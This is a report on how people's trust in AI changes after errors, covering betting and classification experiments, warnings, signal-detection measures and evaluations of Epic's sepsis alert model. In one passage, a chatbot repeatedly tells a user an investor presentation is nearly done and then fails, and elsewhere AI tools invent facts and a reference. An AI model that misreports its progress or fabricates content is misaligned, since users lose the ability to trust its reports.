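| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgments up to question 40 | Correct judgments after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
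| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

A single wrong answer did not lower bets significantly. After five or more, people gradually got better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, but they hardly raised their bets. By the end, the group that had seen five wrong answers could tell them apart almost as well as the control group, but still bet 1.5 cents less per question. At 90% accuracy, each extra cent they bet would have earned about 0.8 cents on average, so the lower bets cost them about 1.2 cents per question. The control group was overcautious too, since at 92% accuracy it would have earned the most by betting the full 10 cents every time.

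The low bets were at least partly reasonable. Only the answers themselves showed that the fault had gone, so a careful person could have treated the whole session as the record of one system. Among answers with a confidence above 70%, she would have seen on average about 14 right and five wrong over the 60 questions. Using Bayes' rule with a uniform prior, she would put the chance that such an answer was right at about 72%. If she had known that the researchers had removed the fault and had counted only the last 45 questions, she would have put it at about 93%. But only about a quarter of the later answers were this confident, so caution about them can't easily account for the whole drop in bets.

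Distrust also spread from one kind of question to another. In another version of the game, the AI answered both trivia and math questions but was confidently wrong about only one kind. Bets fell by about 0.9 cents on that kind and by about 0.5 cents on the other. A person who catches a chatbot inventing a historical fact may also become a little warier of its arithmetic, which is sensible only if the two kinds of error have a common cause.

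The experiment is a limited test of lasting disuse. Participants bet on their own judgment of each answer, so a low bet could reflect doubt about themselves as well as about the AI. They also had no option to stop using the AI. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might weaken feelings of mistrust. Because the AI was simulated, better models don't make the results obsolete, but people's expectations of AI may have changed since the study in 2023, when far fewer people had long experience with chatbots.

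### How much errors lower the price

Anthis and colleagues used a tool closer to current AI products. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by a generative AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten attempts, and the failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. A random price determined whether they got to use it, and those who did paid that price instead of their bid, so participants had no reason to bid more or less than they thought the chance was worth.

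The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. It was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The researchers had expected easy-task errors to damage trust more because they make a tool seem unpredictable. Those errors did lower people's stated expectations of AI slightly more, another case in which people's attitudes didn't match their behavior.

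These bids look more like a general undervaluing of the tool than an overreaction to its errors. Someone who didn't mind risk and expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration would have bid $0.45 after one error, $0.35 after three and $0.25 after five. The actual bids fell by only 6 cents instead of 20, and people undervalued the tool most when it had worked best. Part of the gap may be reasonable, because participants had to write the descriptions themselves and may have doubted that they could.

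The difference from the Dietvorst result may be partly due to the method. When people must choose between the model and themselves for every forecast, a small loss of confidence can look like total rejection, whereas a bid can fall by a cent or two. But the experiment can't show whether distrust lasts, because the tool didn't improve after its errors and participants saw none of its new diagrams until the end of the study. The researchers also had no group that saw a perfect tool, so the effect of a first error remains unknown.

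### Late errors, severe errors and invented facts

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) varied when an error came and how bad it was. They asked 364 people to imagine being military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children. Each person watched an AI classify 14 images. In most groups, the AI wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or at a random point. At the end, participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 5.

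Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last. All the significant differences between individual groups involved military operators who saw a severe error on the last image. The researchers found none among the social media moderators.

People who saw the error first went on to watch the AI get 13 images right. Some of the moderators wrote that this had changed their minds, but some of the military operators were unmoved. One operator wrote that the later successes didn't mean anything because the AI was still "capable of making substantial mistakes", which is a sound argument when failures are rare and severe.

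Each participant rated the AI only once, so an error on the last image was always recent and never followed by successes. The low rating may reflect a temporary shock rather than lasting distrust. Earlier research is also inconclusive. Freel and colleagues cite robot experiments with conflicting results on whether early or late failures do more harm, and an older experiment in which people kept relying on an engine-monitoring system after a simulated catastrophe.

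The kind of error also matters. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how users respond to chatbots' apologies, compared what people wrote after different errors. After a biased answer, 40% called the error minor. When the chatbot invented something, about 18% expressed distrust and 15% said they would use AI differently in future, compared with 9% for each after an ordinary factual error. A further 20% of those who saw an invention said their trust would depend on how the AI performed from then on, which is roughly how someone who updates on evidence should respond. But these are stated intentions, and the study didn't check whether people followed them.

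### Chatbot users who carry on

Some people keep using AI after it makes serious mistakes. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025, using diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices. Among people who felt that AI had made them more capable, even consequential errors did little to change how much they used it.

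One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her with much more important things, including leaving a religious cult. A medical student who had received an invented figure in investment advice laughed off the error and told the researchers he had never trusted the chatbot.

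His case shows that low trust doesn't always protect people from AI errors. He expected errors, but he noticed this one only after a long exchange, and he said it hadn't made him more cautious. He kept using the tool and, as far as the interview shows, didn't check it more carefully.

The study gives little indication of how common such loyalty is, because the researchers recruited people who were already using chatbots every day, which excluded anyone who had given up after a bad mistake. Several of the researchers also worked at Google, which makes its own chatbot. The researchers also did not compare people's use before and after an improvement, although the models behind the chatbots may have changed during those months. The interviews do show that a laboratory experiment with one tool and one task leaves out most of the reasons people put up with errors.

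### Telling people about a new version

A hospital can tell its staff that it has replaced a tool, and some evidence suggests this helps. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) describes an experiment by Pareek and colleagues in which just notifying users of a model update could help repair trust after failures. But it also cites Zhang and colleagues, who found that users often kept trusting a model when an update made it worse. If people assume that newer means better, a notice can restore trust that a product hasn't earned. It would be safer to tell staff which failures the developer fixed and how the new version performed in testing.

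A notice may also change what people say without changing what they do. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes several ways people can fail to learn from feedback about an AI. Their stated belief may not change, it may change in the right direction but too little, or it may change while their reliance stays the same. A manager who surveys nurses after an update could therefore see reported trust recover while the nurses keep dismissing alerts. Repeated surveys could also miss a real recovery, because people who are asked the same question many times may get tired and repeat their last answer.

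Beacock and colleagues followed people outside the laboratory but did not control which errors they saw, and the experiments that did control the errors were short. A better test would give an improved version to people who had worked with a faulty one, tell a random half of them about the change, and record for several weeks which outputs they followed and which of those were right. Hospitals that replaced their sepsis models did something similar, but without random assignment.

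### What makes distrust last

The size of a failure seems to matter more than whether one occurs. In the betting game, one confidently wrong answer made little difference, five lowered bets lastingly, and nine lowered them no further than five. A severe failure can have a similar effect without being repeated, as it did for the imagined military operators. People have more time to see the tool work again after an early failure, but in the betting game 45 normal answers weren't enough to restore trust.

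Perceived benefit has the opposite effect. The business owner could weigh one disaster against months of help, while participants in the experiments had only seen the AI perform for a few minutes. Nurses answering sepsis alerts are probably more like the participants, because the alerts mostly benefit patients.

People also drop a tool more easily when they have something else to use, though none of these experimenters set out to test this. Participants in the Dietvorst studies could use their own forecasts with no extra effort. They appeared more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts than when it was their own, although the researchers warn against comparing separate experiments too closely. Someone who can't do the task alone, or would need all night to do it, has more reason to forgive an error.

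Finally, it matters whether people can stop using the tool. Participants in the betting game had to judge every answer and always found out whether it was right, yet their bets still stayed low. If they had been allowed to stop using the tool after the fifth wrong answer, the hot stove effect could have made their distrust last much longer.

Even people who keep using a tool may draw the wrong lessons from it. In Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust*, Francis de Véricourt argues that people may override algorithms because they learn badly when they judge a machine only by whether its predictions come true, rather than because they distrust machines. Requiring people to use a tool therefore solves only part of the problem. For example, a nurse who has to answer every alert still needs to hear which patients turned out to have sepsis.

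## Does wariness help people catch an AI's errors?

Distrust makes people accept fewer of an AI's outputs, which protects them only if they reject mainly the wrong ones. In experiments, this has depended more on whether people had some way to recognize an error than on how wary they were.

### Accepting less and judging better

Suppose an AI produces 100 outputs, 80 right and 20 wrong, and three people each decide which to accept. In the last column, a decision is correct if the person accepts a right output or rejects a wrong one.

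| User | Right outputs accepted (of 80) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | D-prime | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting user | 72 | 14 | 0.76 | 78 |
| Blanket skeptic | 47 | 6 | 0.75 | 61 |
| Discriminating skeptic | 70 | 6 | 1.67 | 84 |

D-prime measures how well a user tells right outputs from wrong ones, separately from how readily the user accepts outputs. It comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that each output seems more or less plausible to the user, who accepts every output above some cut-off in plausibility. Right outputs seem more plausible on average, but some wrong ones seem more plausible than some right ones. If plausibility follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong outputs, d-prime is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations.

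D-prime is the z-score of the acceptance rate for right outputs minus the z-score of the rate for wrong ones. A rate's z-score is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of cases below it. The trusting user accepts 90% of right outputs (z = 1.282) and 70% of wrong ones (z = 0.524), so d-prime is 1.282 − 0.524, or about 0.76. The blanket skeptic accepts 58.75% of right outputs (z = 0.221) and 30% of wrong ones (z = −0.524), which gives about 0.75. The discriminating skeptic accepts 87.5% (z = 1.150) and 30% (z = −0.524), which gives about 1.67.

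The blanket skeptic has a stricter cut-off than the trusting user but is no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. She blocks eight more errors but also rejects 25 more right outputs. That is worthwhile if accepting a wrong output is more than about three times as bad as rejecting a right one, so blanket skepticism can be sensible when errors are dangerous. But only the discriminating skeptic shows protective skepticism, because she blocks the same eight extra errors while rejecting only two more right outputs than the trusting user.

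If a hospital counted only the errors its staff accepted, the two skeptics would look the same, because each accepts six errors. To distinguish them, the hospital would also have to count the correct outputs each one rejected. Many studies of distrust report only one of these two counts.

### An instruction to be skeptical

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, measured both. They ran four experiments, two in a laboratory and two online, with a total of 131 people. Some participants told real photographs apart from AI-generated images. Others sorted geometric shapes into two types, using rules they had to work out from examples. Everyone did the task alone first, then again in a later session with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The three best performers in the second session won a bonus (€40 in the laboratory).

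The researchers had made up the suggestions. For the first 72 images, each suggestion had a 90% chance of being right. That chance fell to 75%, then 60%, then 45%, for 24 images each, and returned to 90% for the last 72. Over the whole session, about 80% of the suggestions were right, as in the example above.

Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the AI performed well but could make some errors, and to use its suggestions. They told the other group the same about the AI's performance, but added that some errors might be obvious to humans and that intuition was a useful guide to the rest. They advised this group to use the suggestions but stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on them.

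The instruction made almost no difference to which suggestions people accepted. The table counts a suggestion as accepted if the participant's answer matched it. Switching to a suggestion means accepting it after giving the opposite answer on one's own.

| | Told to be skeptical | Not told to be skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right suggestions | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Accepted wrong suggestions | 44.2% | 46.0% |
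| Switched to right suggestions | 74.4% | 74.0% |
| Switched to wrong suggestions | 34.3% | 34.8% |
| D-prime for accepting suggestions | 1.19 | 1.17 |

The counts behind these percentages also show that people's own judgment added little. Participants classified about 66% of images correctly alone and 79% with suggestions, but they would have scored 80% by accepting every suggestion. When a suggestion was wrong, they were correct 55% of the time, compared with 67% when they had judged the same images alone.

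In their own analysis, Peters and Scharlau instead use d-prime to measure how well people told the two types of image apart, such as real photographs from fakes, not how well they told right suggestions from wrong ones. They calculated each person's score with and without suggestions and took the difference, so that people who were naturally good at the task wouldn't distort the comparison. They then repeated the calculation separately for right and wrong suggestions. Someone who relied on the AI appropriately would gain a lot from right suggestions and lose almost nothing from wrong ones, while someone who simply followed it would gain from right suggestions but lose from wrong ones.

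Participants came closer to just following the AI's suggestions. Right suggestions raised the score by 1.5 in the group given no skeptical instruction and by 1.4 in the skeptical group, while wrong suggestions lowered it by 0.68 and 0.64 respectively. Only the difference in gains was statistically credible, and it was small. If the instruction did anything, it made people very slightly more like the blanket skeptic.

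Overall, suggestions improved the score by 0.89 without the instruction and by 0.85 with it. Peters and Scharlau describe this as worse performance in their abstract, but the ranges of plausible values for the two groups overlap almost completely. The skeptical group improved more in only one of the four experiments, the laboratory version of the shapes task. It is safer to conclude that the instruction didn't help than that it did harm.

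### Distrust that changed nothing

The same experiments tested whether a run of errors makes people better at spotting later ones. Peters and Scharlau expected participants to score higher after the run than before it. Participants' scores fell from about 2.0 to between 1.3 and 1.4 during the run, then returned to 2.0 in both groups.

Participants did notice the errors. They reported less trust and more distrust, although not while the suggestions were still 75% accurate. The paper's abstract mistakenly reports that trust rose after the decline, but its results section shows that it fell. Peters likewise explains in *AI study shows*, Paderborn University's press release about the research, that people trusted the AI less once its advice got worse, and that their trust did not return to its original level when the advice improved. So some distrust outlasted the fault, as in the betting game,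 but this time people's performance recovered anyway. By the end they also reported using the advice about as much as at the start.

Differences between individuals were larger than differences between groups. People who reported more distrust lost less from wrong suggestions (a correlation of 0.32) and gained less from right ones (−0.26). These correlations are modest, and skill may explain part of them, since people who are good at a task have less to gain from advice and more reason to doubt it. But they fit a general skepticism toward all suggestions much better than an ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

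The instruction may have failed for several reasons. Both groups knew that the AI made errors, so the skeptical group only heard a stronger version of the same message. In his doctoral dissertation, *Healthy Distrust in the Context of Artificial Intelligence*, Peters (2025) suggests that people's experience with the suggestions may have mattered more than anything they read beforehand, and he recommends testing repeated warnings. The design also gave skeptical people little help in spotting errors. The errors were random, so there was no pattern to learn, and the paper describes feedback only for the practice rounds. Some people could barely do the task alone, and in pilot tests of the shapes, a few never worked out the rules.

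### Knowing that AI makes mistakes

Outside this experiment, too, people who say they distrust AI don't necessarily correct it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts the same student work with a deliberately inaccurate score, randomly labeled as coming from a person or an AI. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* reports that the experts were more than 1,300 teachers in Greece, and that they were more likely to let an unfairly harsh grade stand if they thought an AI had given it. Yet teachers say they distrust AI, according to the title of an article by Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*.

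Expert knowledge of how AI fails isn't enough either. Maxim Topaz, who leads a team at Columbia University developing AI for healthcare, told Fortune (2026) that an AI tool he used for grammar and formatting had inserted a fabricated source into his scientific paper. He knew that such tools invent references, but he learned of this one only when the journal asked about it, a few weeks after he submitted the paper. The task was routine, and he had no particular reason to check the references.

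These cases involve general doubts about AI rather than distrust that followed a particular failure, but they still weaken the assumption that wary people are vigilant. Checking takes attention at a particular moment, and a person can doubt AI in general without knowing when to check.

People can also reject correct suggestions from an AI. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) reports a field study of students who used ChatGPT to answer quiz questions. In 46 cases, nearly 15% of the total, students ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly. In only 13 cases, about 4%, they followed an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer. The researchers took this as a sign that the students were thinking critically and not relying on AI too much. But the 46 cases are disuse, and the counts reveal little about how well the students could tell good suggestions from bad. If ChatGPT was usually right, they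 had many more chances to reject a correct answer than to accept a wrong one.

### Warnings that worked

The most encouraging evidence on warnings comes from *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Participants played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. The more common color determined the diagnosis. A simulated AI suggested an answer for each of 60 samples and was right about 50. It was wrong about all ten samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light.

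In the first experiment, 175 students used the AI. The researchers told one group that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, told another that 80% were correct, and gave a third no figure. On the samples that the AI always got wrong, the groups' error rates were 13%, 20% and 29%, respectively. The group told that 20% were wrong made significantly fewer of these errors than the group given no figure, though only in the second half of the AI-assisted trials. The group told that 80% were correct did not differ significantly from either.

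In the second experiment, with 198 people online, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes was enough to help people catch the AI's errors. This time the AI was always wrong about samples with 60% dark cells. People misclassified about 17% of these samples if they had read the warning and about 30% if they hadn't. On the equally difficult samples with 40% dark cells, where the AI was right, both groups made errors about 6% of the time. The average error rates on these two types of sample give a d-prime of about 2.5 with the warning and 2.1 without it. The warned group was therefore better at judging the suggestions, and didn't simply accept fewer of them.

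The warning still had an effect after Vicente and Matute turned off the AI and asked everyone to classify more samples alone. People who had not read the warning still made the AI's characteristic error about 27% of the time, twice as often as those who had. People who have picked up an AI's mistakes in this way are poorly placed to catch them. Vicente and Matute also mention a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions.

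But this test was unusually favorable to wariness. Anyone could check a suggestion by looking at the colors, and everyone had to pass a practice round first. People who doubted the AI could see the right answer for themselves, which may be why their doubts didn't lead them to reject correct suggestions. They also had almost nothing to gain from using the AI. In the third experiment, people who had both the AI and the warning still made more errors than people who worked without any AI.

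People can know roughly how often an AI is wrong and still fail to recognize its errors. At the end of the first experiment, participants estimated how often the AI had been wrong. The group that had received no figure came closest to the true rate of about 17%, with an average estimate of 22%, but had followed the AI's wrong suggestions most often.

Results from other studies of warnings conflict, and timing may be one reason. Peters and Scharlau cite a 2024 experiment in which a disclaimer shown before a conversation with a chatbot did not change people's attitudes to its answers. In another experiment from the same year, a disclaimer that stayed on the screen throughout reduced overreliance. Lessons have also had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI-literacy lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task.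 It also cites a 2025 preprint that, according to its title, found that a short lesson did not reduce overreliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations.

### Experiencing failures firsthand

The case for protective skepticism is stronger for catching errors, and it starts with how people monitor automation whose reliability seems constant. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked 40 people to fly a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The share of malfunctions the system detected stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

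After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed. This suggests that people may stay more alert when their tool's reliability has visibly varied. But some people in the constant group had a system that missed many malfunctions, so frequent failures alone don't seem to keep people watchful. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. They probably had too little attention to spare in the full simulation, and a nurse with several patients has the same problem.

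For *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some of them experienced the aid failing to raise an alarm, while the rest were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced the misses later checked more carefully for faults the aid hadn't announced, and they made fewer omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the aid is silent.

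However, they were no more careful about the aid's diagnoses, and they made no fewer commission errors, which means following wrong recommendations. They had learned to distrust only the function they had seen fail, unlike the people in the betting game, who became warier of an AI's math after it got trivia wrong. But this specific distrust left the aid's users unprepared for a different kind of failure. For example, a nurse who has learned from a missed case to check on patients without alerts may still accept a wrong treatment recommendation.

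With only 24 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on commission errors. Still, its result fits the view in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The review reports this bias in experts and beginners, and in teams and individuals. Vicente and Matute have since shown that a warning can reduce it in an easy task, but even the participants they warned followed some suggestions that a glance at the picture would have shown to be wrong.

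The bias also affects people in healthcare. Vicente and Matute cite five studies from 2021 to 2023 as evidence that incorrect AI suggestions lead to mistakes there. They also cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail from the beginning became less inclined to follow its advice. To avoid this effect, they kept errors out of the first ten trials of their own experiments. But both skeptics in the table follow less advice, so this effect doesn't distinguish between them. Vicente and Matute warn that a bad first impression can also make people too reluctant to use an AI.

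### What people need in order to learn from a failure

Together, these results suggest that failures improve people's judgment when the errors have a recognizable pattern, people can check an output, and they find out whether they were right. No single experiment has varied all three conditions, so this inference comes from comparing studies that also differ in other ways.

A pattern in an AI's errors can turn an average user into a discriminating one without any extra skill. Suppose the AI in the first example advises on hospital patients, and 14 of its 20 wrong outputs, along with ten of the right ones, concern people on dialysis. A nurse who rejects all 24 dialysis outputs and accepts the rest will accept 70 right outputs and six wrong ones, the same as the discriminating skeptic, without having to judge any individual case. If the 14 errors were scattered at random, as errors were in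 Peters and Scharlau's experiments, remembering every one would not help her predict the next.

She would do even better by checking the 24 dialysis outputs instead of rejecting them. If her checks were accurate, she would catch the 14 errors and keep all 80 right outputs. Checking 24 outputs chosen at random would catch only about five errors. Knowing where a tool fails therefore helps people catch more errors with the same effort.

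But some outputs are very hard to check. Peters points out that a person who could always tell right outputs from wrong ones would already know the answers and wouldn't need the AI's support. This problem is serious when a person has the same information as the AI and less skill in using it, as with a convincing fake photograph. It is less serious when checking an answer is easier than producing one, or when the person knows something the AI doesn't. A reader can look up a reference supplied by a chatbot, and a nurse at the bedside may see that a patient is confused before anyone enters it in the record.

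Designers can make an AI's answers easier to check, but they can also make them more persuasive without making errors easier to spot. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarizes research in which explanations increased people's trust in correct and incorrect suggestions alike, while sources encouraged people to accept correct suggestions and discouraged them from accepting incorrect ones. In the terms of the first example, explanations mostly loosened the cut-off, and sources raised d-prime. Sources probably help because a reader can compare them with the claim, whereas an explanation may be fluent and wrong, just like the answer it supports.

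Feedback lets people discover a pattern and find out whether their checks work. That may be why people in the betting game gradually got better at spotting errors after a run of them, while Peters and Scharlau's participants performed no better after the bad stretch than before it. Peters and Scharlau describe no such feedback for their main task.

As the hot stove effect implies, people get the least feedback about what they reject. The blanket skeptic rejects 47 outputs, and 33 of them are right. If her hospital followed up ten of the 47 at random and told her the results, she would find that about seven were right. She would learn much more about her own judgment from this than from a list of the errors she had avoided.

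## Were clinicians right to ignore the first Epic sepsis alerts?

Clinicians at the University of Michigan were mostly right to ignore the alerts. Researchers there compared the first Epic model's scores with what happened to patients, and their figures imply that only about one flagged patient in 38 had sepsis that clinicians were not treating in time. Such cases were almost as common among patients the model hadn't flagged. But when MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, sent the same model's alerts to physicians and pharmacists, patients got antibiotics almost an hour sooner.

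### How the model worked

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection gets out of control and its organs begin to fail. One in three patients who die in US hospitals has it, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and intravenous fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

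How urgently a patient needs antibiotics depends on how ill they are. HealthDay's *NEWS2 Scores Can ID Patients With Suspected Sepsis Needing Timely Treatment* describes a study of almost 100,000 hospital encounters. Among patients in shock, whose blood pressure had fallen dangerously low, mortality rose by 1.5 percentage points with each extra hour before antibiotics. It rose by 0.4 points among patients without shock whose bedside measurements were very abnormal, and the researchers found no link between delay and mortality in milder cases.

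Epic designed version 1 of its sepsis model (v1) to help staff start treatment sooner. It is a logistic regression, which multiplies each item in a patient's record by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk score from 0 to 100. Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing informatics, told Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that the model used 50 variables, including vital signs, test results, medication orders and past hospital stays. The software recalculated the score every 15 to 20 minutes. Each hospital chose the score that triggered an alert, and Epic recommended one between 5 and 8.

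Epic built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. It used billing codes to identify which patients had developed sepsis, and it set the time of onset as the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, who helped lead the Michigan research, objected that billing practices differ between hospitals and that clinicians sometimes miss sepsis, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. A model trained this way learns to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians will recognize and when they will recognize them.

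The model's inputs also included antibiotic orders, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) call this label leakage in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, and they warn that it can make a model look accurate without giving clinicians new information.

### What the Michigan researchers found

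*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospitalizations at a university medical center between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them, about 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 or more that Epic had claimed in its information sheet.

With the alert threshold set at 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, including 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis, for a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12%. Of the patients with sepsis it flagged, 183 had not received antibiotics before onset or within three hours afterward. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the patients with sepsis whom the model missed got antibiotics in time, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table.

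| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, antibiotics in time | 660 | about 1,030 | about 1,690 |
| Sepsis, antibiotics not in time | 183 | about 680 | about 860 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

By these counts, staff would have to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Healthcare Innovation gives a figure of 15 for a system that alerts only once per patient, which doesn't match these counts. It also reports that staff would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one if they reexamined patients every time the score exceeded the threshold, looking for sepsis that would develop within four hours.

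Patients without an alert were only slightly less likely to have sepsis than patients overall (about 5.4% versus 6.6%), so a nurse who took the lack of an alert as reassurance would have been relying on the model too much. In an editorial published with the study, Habib (2021) advised caution with any model whose sensitivity and specificity add up to less than 1.5, where 1 is no better than chance and 2 is perfect. Specificity at Michigan was 83%, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021), so v1 scored 1.16. Van Calster and colleagues object to weighting the two equally, but 1.16 is low enough that the objection hardly matters.

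### The patients clinicians hadn't treated in time

Epic and its critics both cite the 183 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who did not get antibiotics in time. Epic's statement, quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, described them as patients "who otherwise might have been missed". They were 7% of all the patients with sepsis, although Jercich's article describes them as 7% of those whom clinicians missed. About 860 patients did not get antibiotics in time, and the model flagged 21% of them. It flagged 39% of the patients whom clinicians treated in time, so it was better at finding the cases where staff needed less help.

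Late antibiotics are only a rough sign that clinicians missed a case. A doctor may recognize sepsis promptly but be slow to treat it, in which case an alert adds nothing to the diagnosis. But an alert might have led to earlier treatment for some of the 660 patients who got antibiotics in time, since "in time" included the first three hours after onset.

If the figure of 183 is accurate, 2.6% of flagged patients were extra cases, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one. The C/B threshold can be applied to these extra cases if B is redefined as the benefit of treating a patient who would otherwise have waited. Checking is worthwhile only if B is more than about 38 times C, the burden of a check. Checking 100 flagged patients brings a net gain of about 31C if B is 50C, but a net loss of about 21C if B is 30C.

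The burden is easier to judge in hours. Suppose each check takes ten minutes and each extra case gets antibiotics three hours sooner. If the link between delay and death that HealthDay describes is causal, the earlier treatment would lower the risk of death by 4.5 percentage points for patients in shock and by 1.2 points for those seriously ill but not in shock. Saving one life would then take about 140 hours of checking if all the extra cases were in shock, and about 530 hours if all were seriously ill but not in shock. Many hospitals would consider even 530 hours worthwhile.

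The calculation is much less favorable if staff have to respond to every repeated alert. If the same share of detected cases were ones that clinicians would not have treated in time, 109 checks per detected case would mean about 500 for each of those cases, and the hours per life saved would rise about thirteenfold.

The C/B threshold compares checking a flagged patient with doing something else of fixed value, but a nurse with ten spare minutes could instead examine a patient the model hadn't flagged. About 2.2% of unflagged patients had sepsis that clinicians didn't treat in time, compared with 2.6% of flagged patients. If finding one such case justifies checking 38 flagged patients, it probably also justifies checking 46 unflagged ones. The severity of sepsis is therefore a reason to examine more patients, but only a weak reason to let v1 choose them. Unlike random selection, an alert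 also suggests when to look, but these totals can't show how much that was worth.

### Did the model find sepsis before clinicians did?

Kamran and colleagues examined 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They recorded when clinicians first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate measurement (a blood test used to judge how severe sepsis is), and treated the earliest of these orders as a sign that someone already suspected sepsis. In about 85% of the hospitalizations with sepsis, that order came before the patient met the formal criteria for the condition.

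They then tested the same model three times, each time leaving out more of its later scores.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model's high AUROC of 0.87 includes scores from patients who already had sepsis and were being treated for it. Before clinicians had placed any sepsis-related orders, the model did slightly worse than guessing. Its PPV at that stage was 5%, about the same as the share of all patients who developed sepsis, so an alert gave staff essentially no information about whom to examine.

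Kamran and colleagues compare this 5% with a PPV of 60%, which earlier work had suggested as a reasonable balance between alert fatigue and better decisions. That seems too strict, because under the C/B threshold a hospital that required 60% would be valuing a true alert at less than two checks. But a PPV no higher than the base rate is poor at any threshold, because the hospital could do as well without the model.

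The test may have been somewhat unfair to v1. The model had less information early in a hospital stay, and a simpler model that the researchers built without data on clinicians' orders also got worse, from 0.60 to 0.51. The researchers also judged each hospitalization by its highest score. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria within about five hours of admission, while those without it stayed for a median of 86 hours, so some patients without sepsis had many more chances to reach a high score.

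A lactate measurement also doesn't prove that a doctor has recognized sepsis, and an alert might still speed up treatment after the test. When the researchers counted only orders for antibiotics and fluids as recognition, the AUROC was 0.55, still close to chance.

### More alerts, fewer patients

The burden of alerts can change even when the software doesn't. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted v1's alerts at four health systems around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, using a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day. Between three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it, daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

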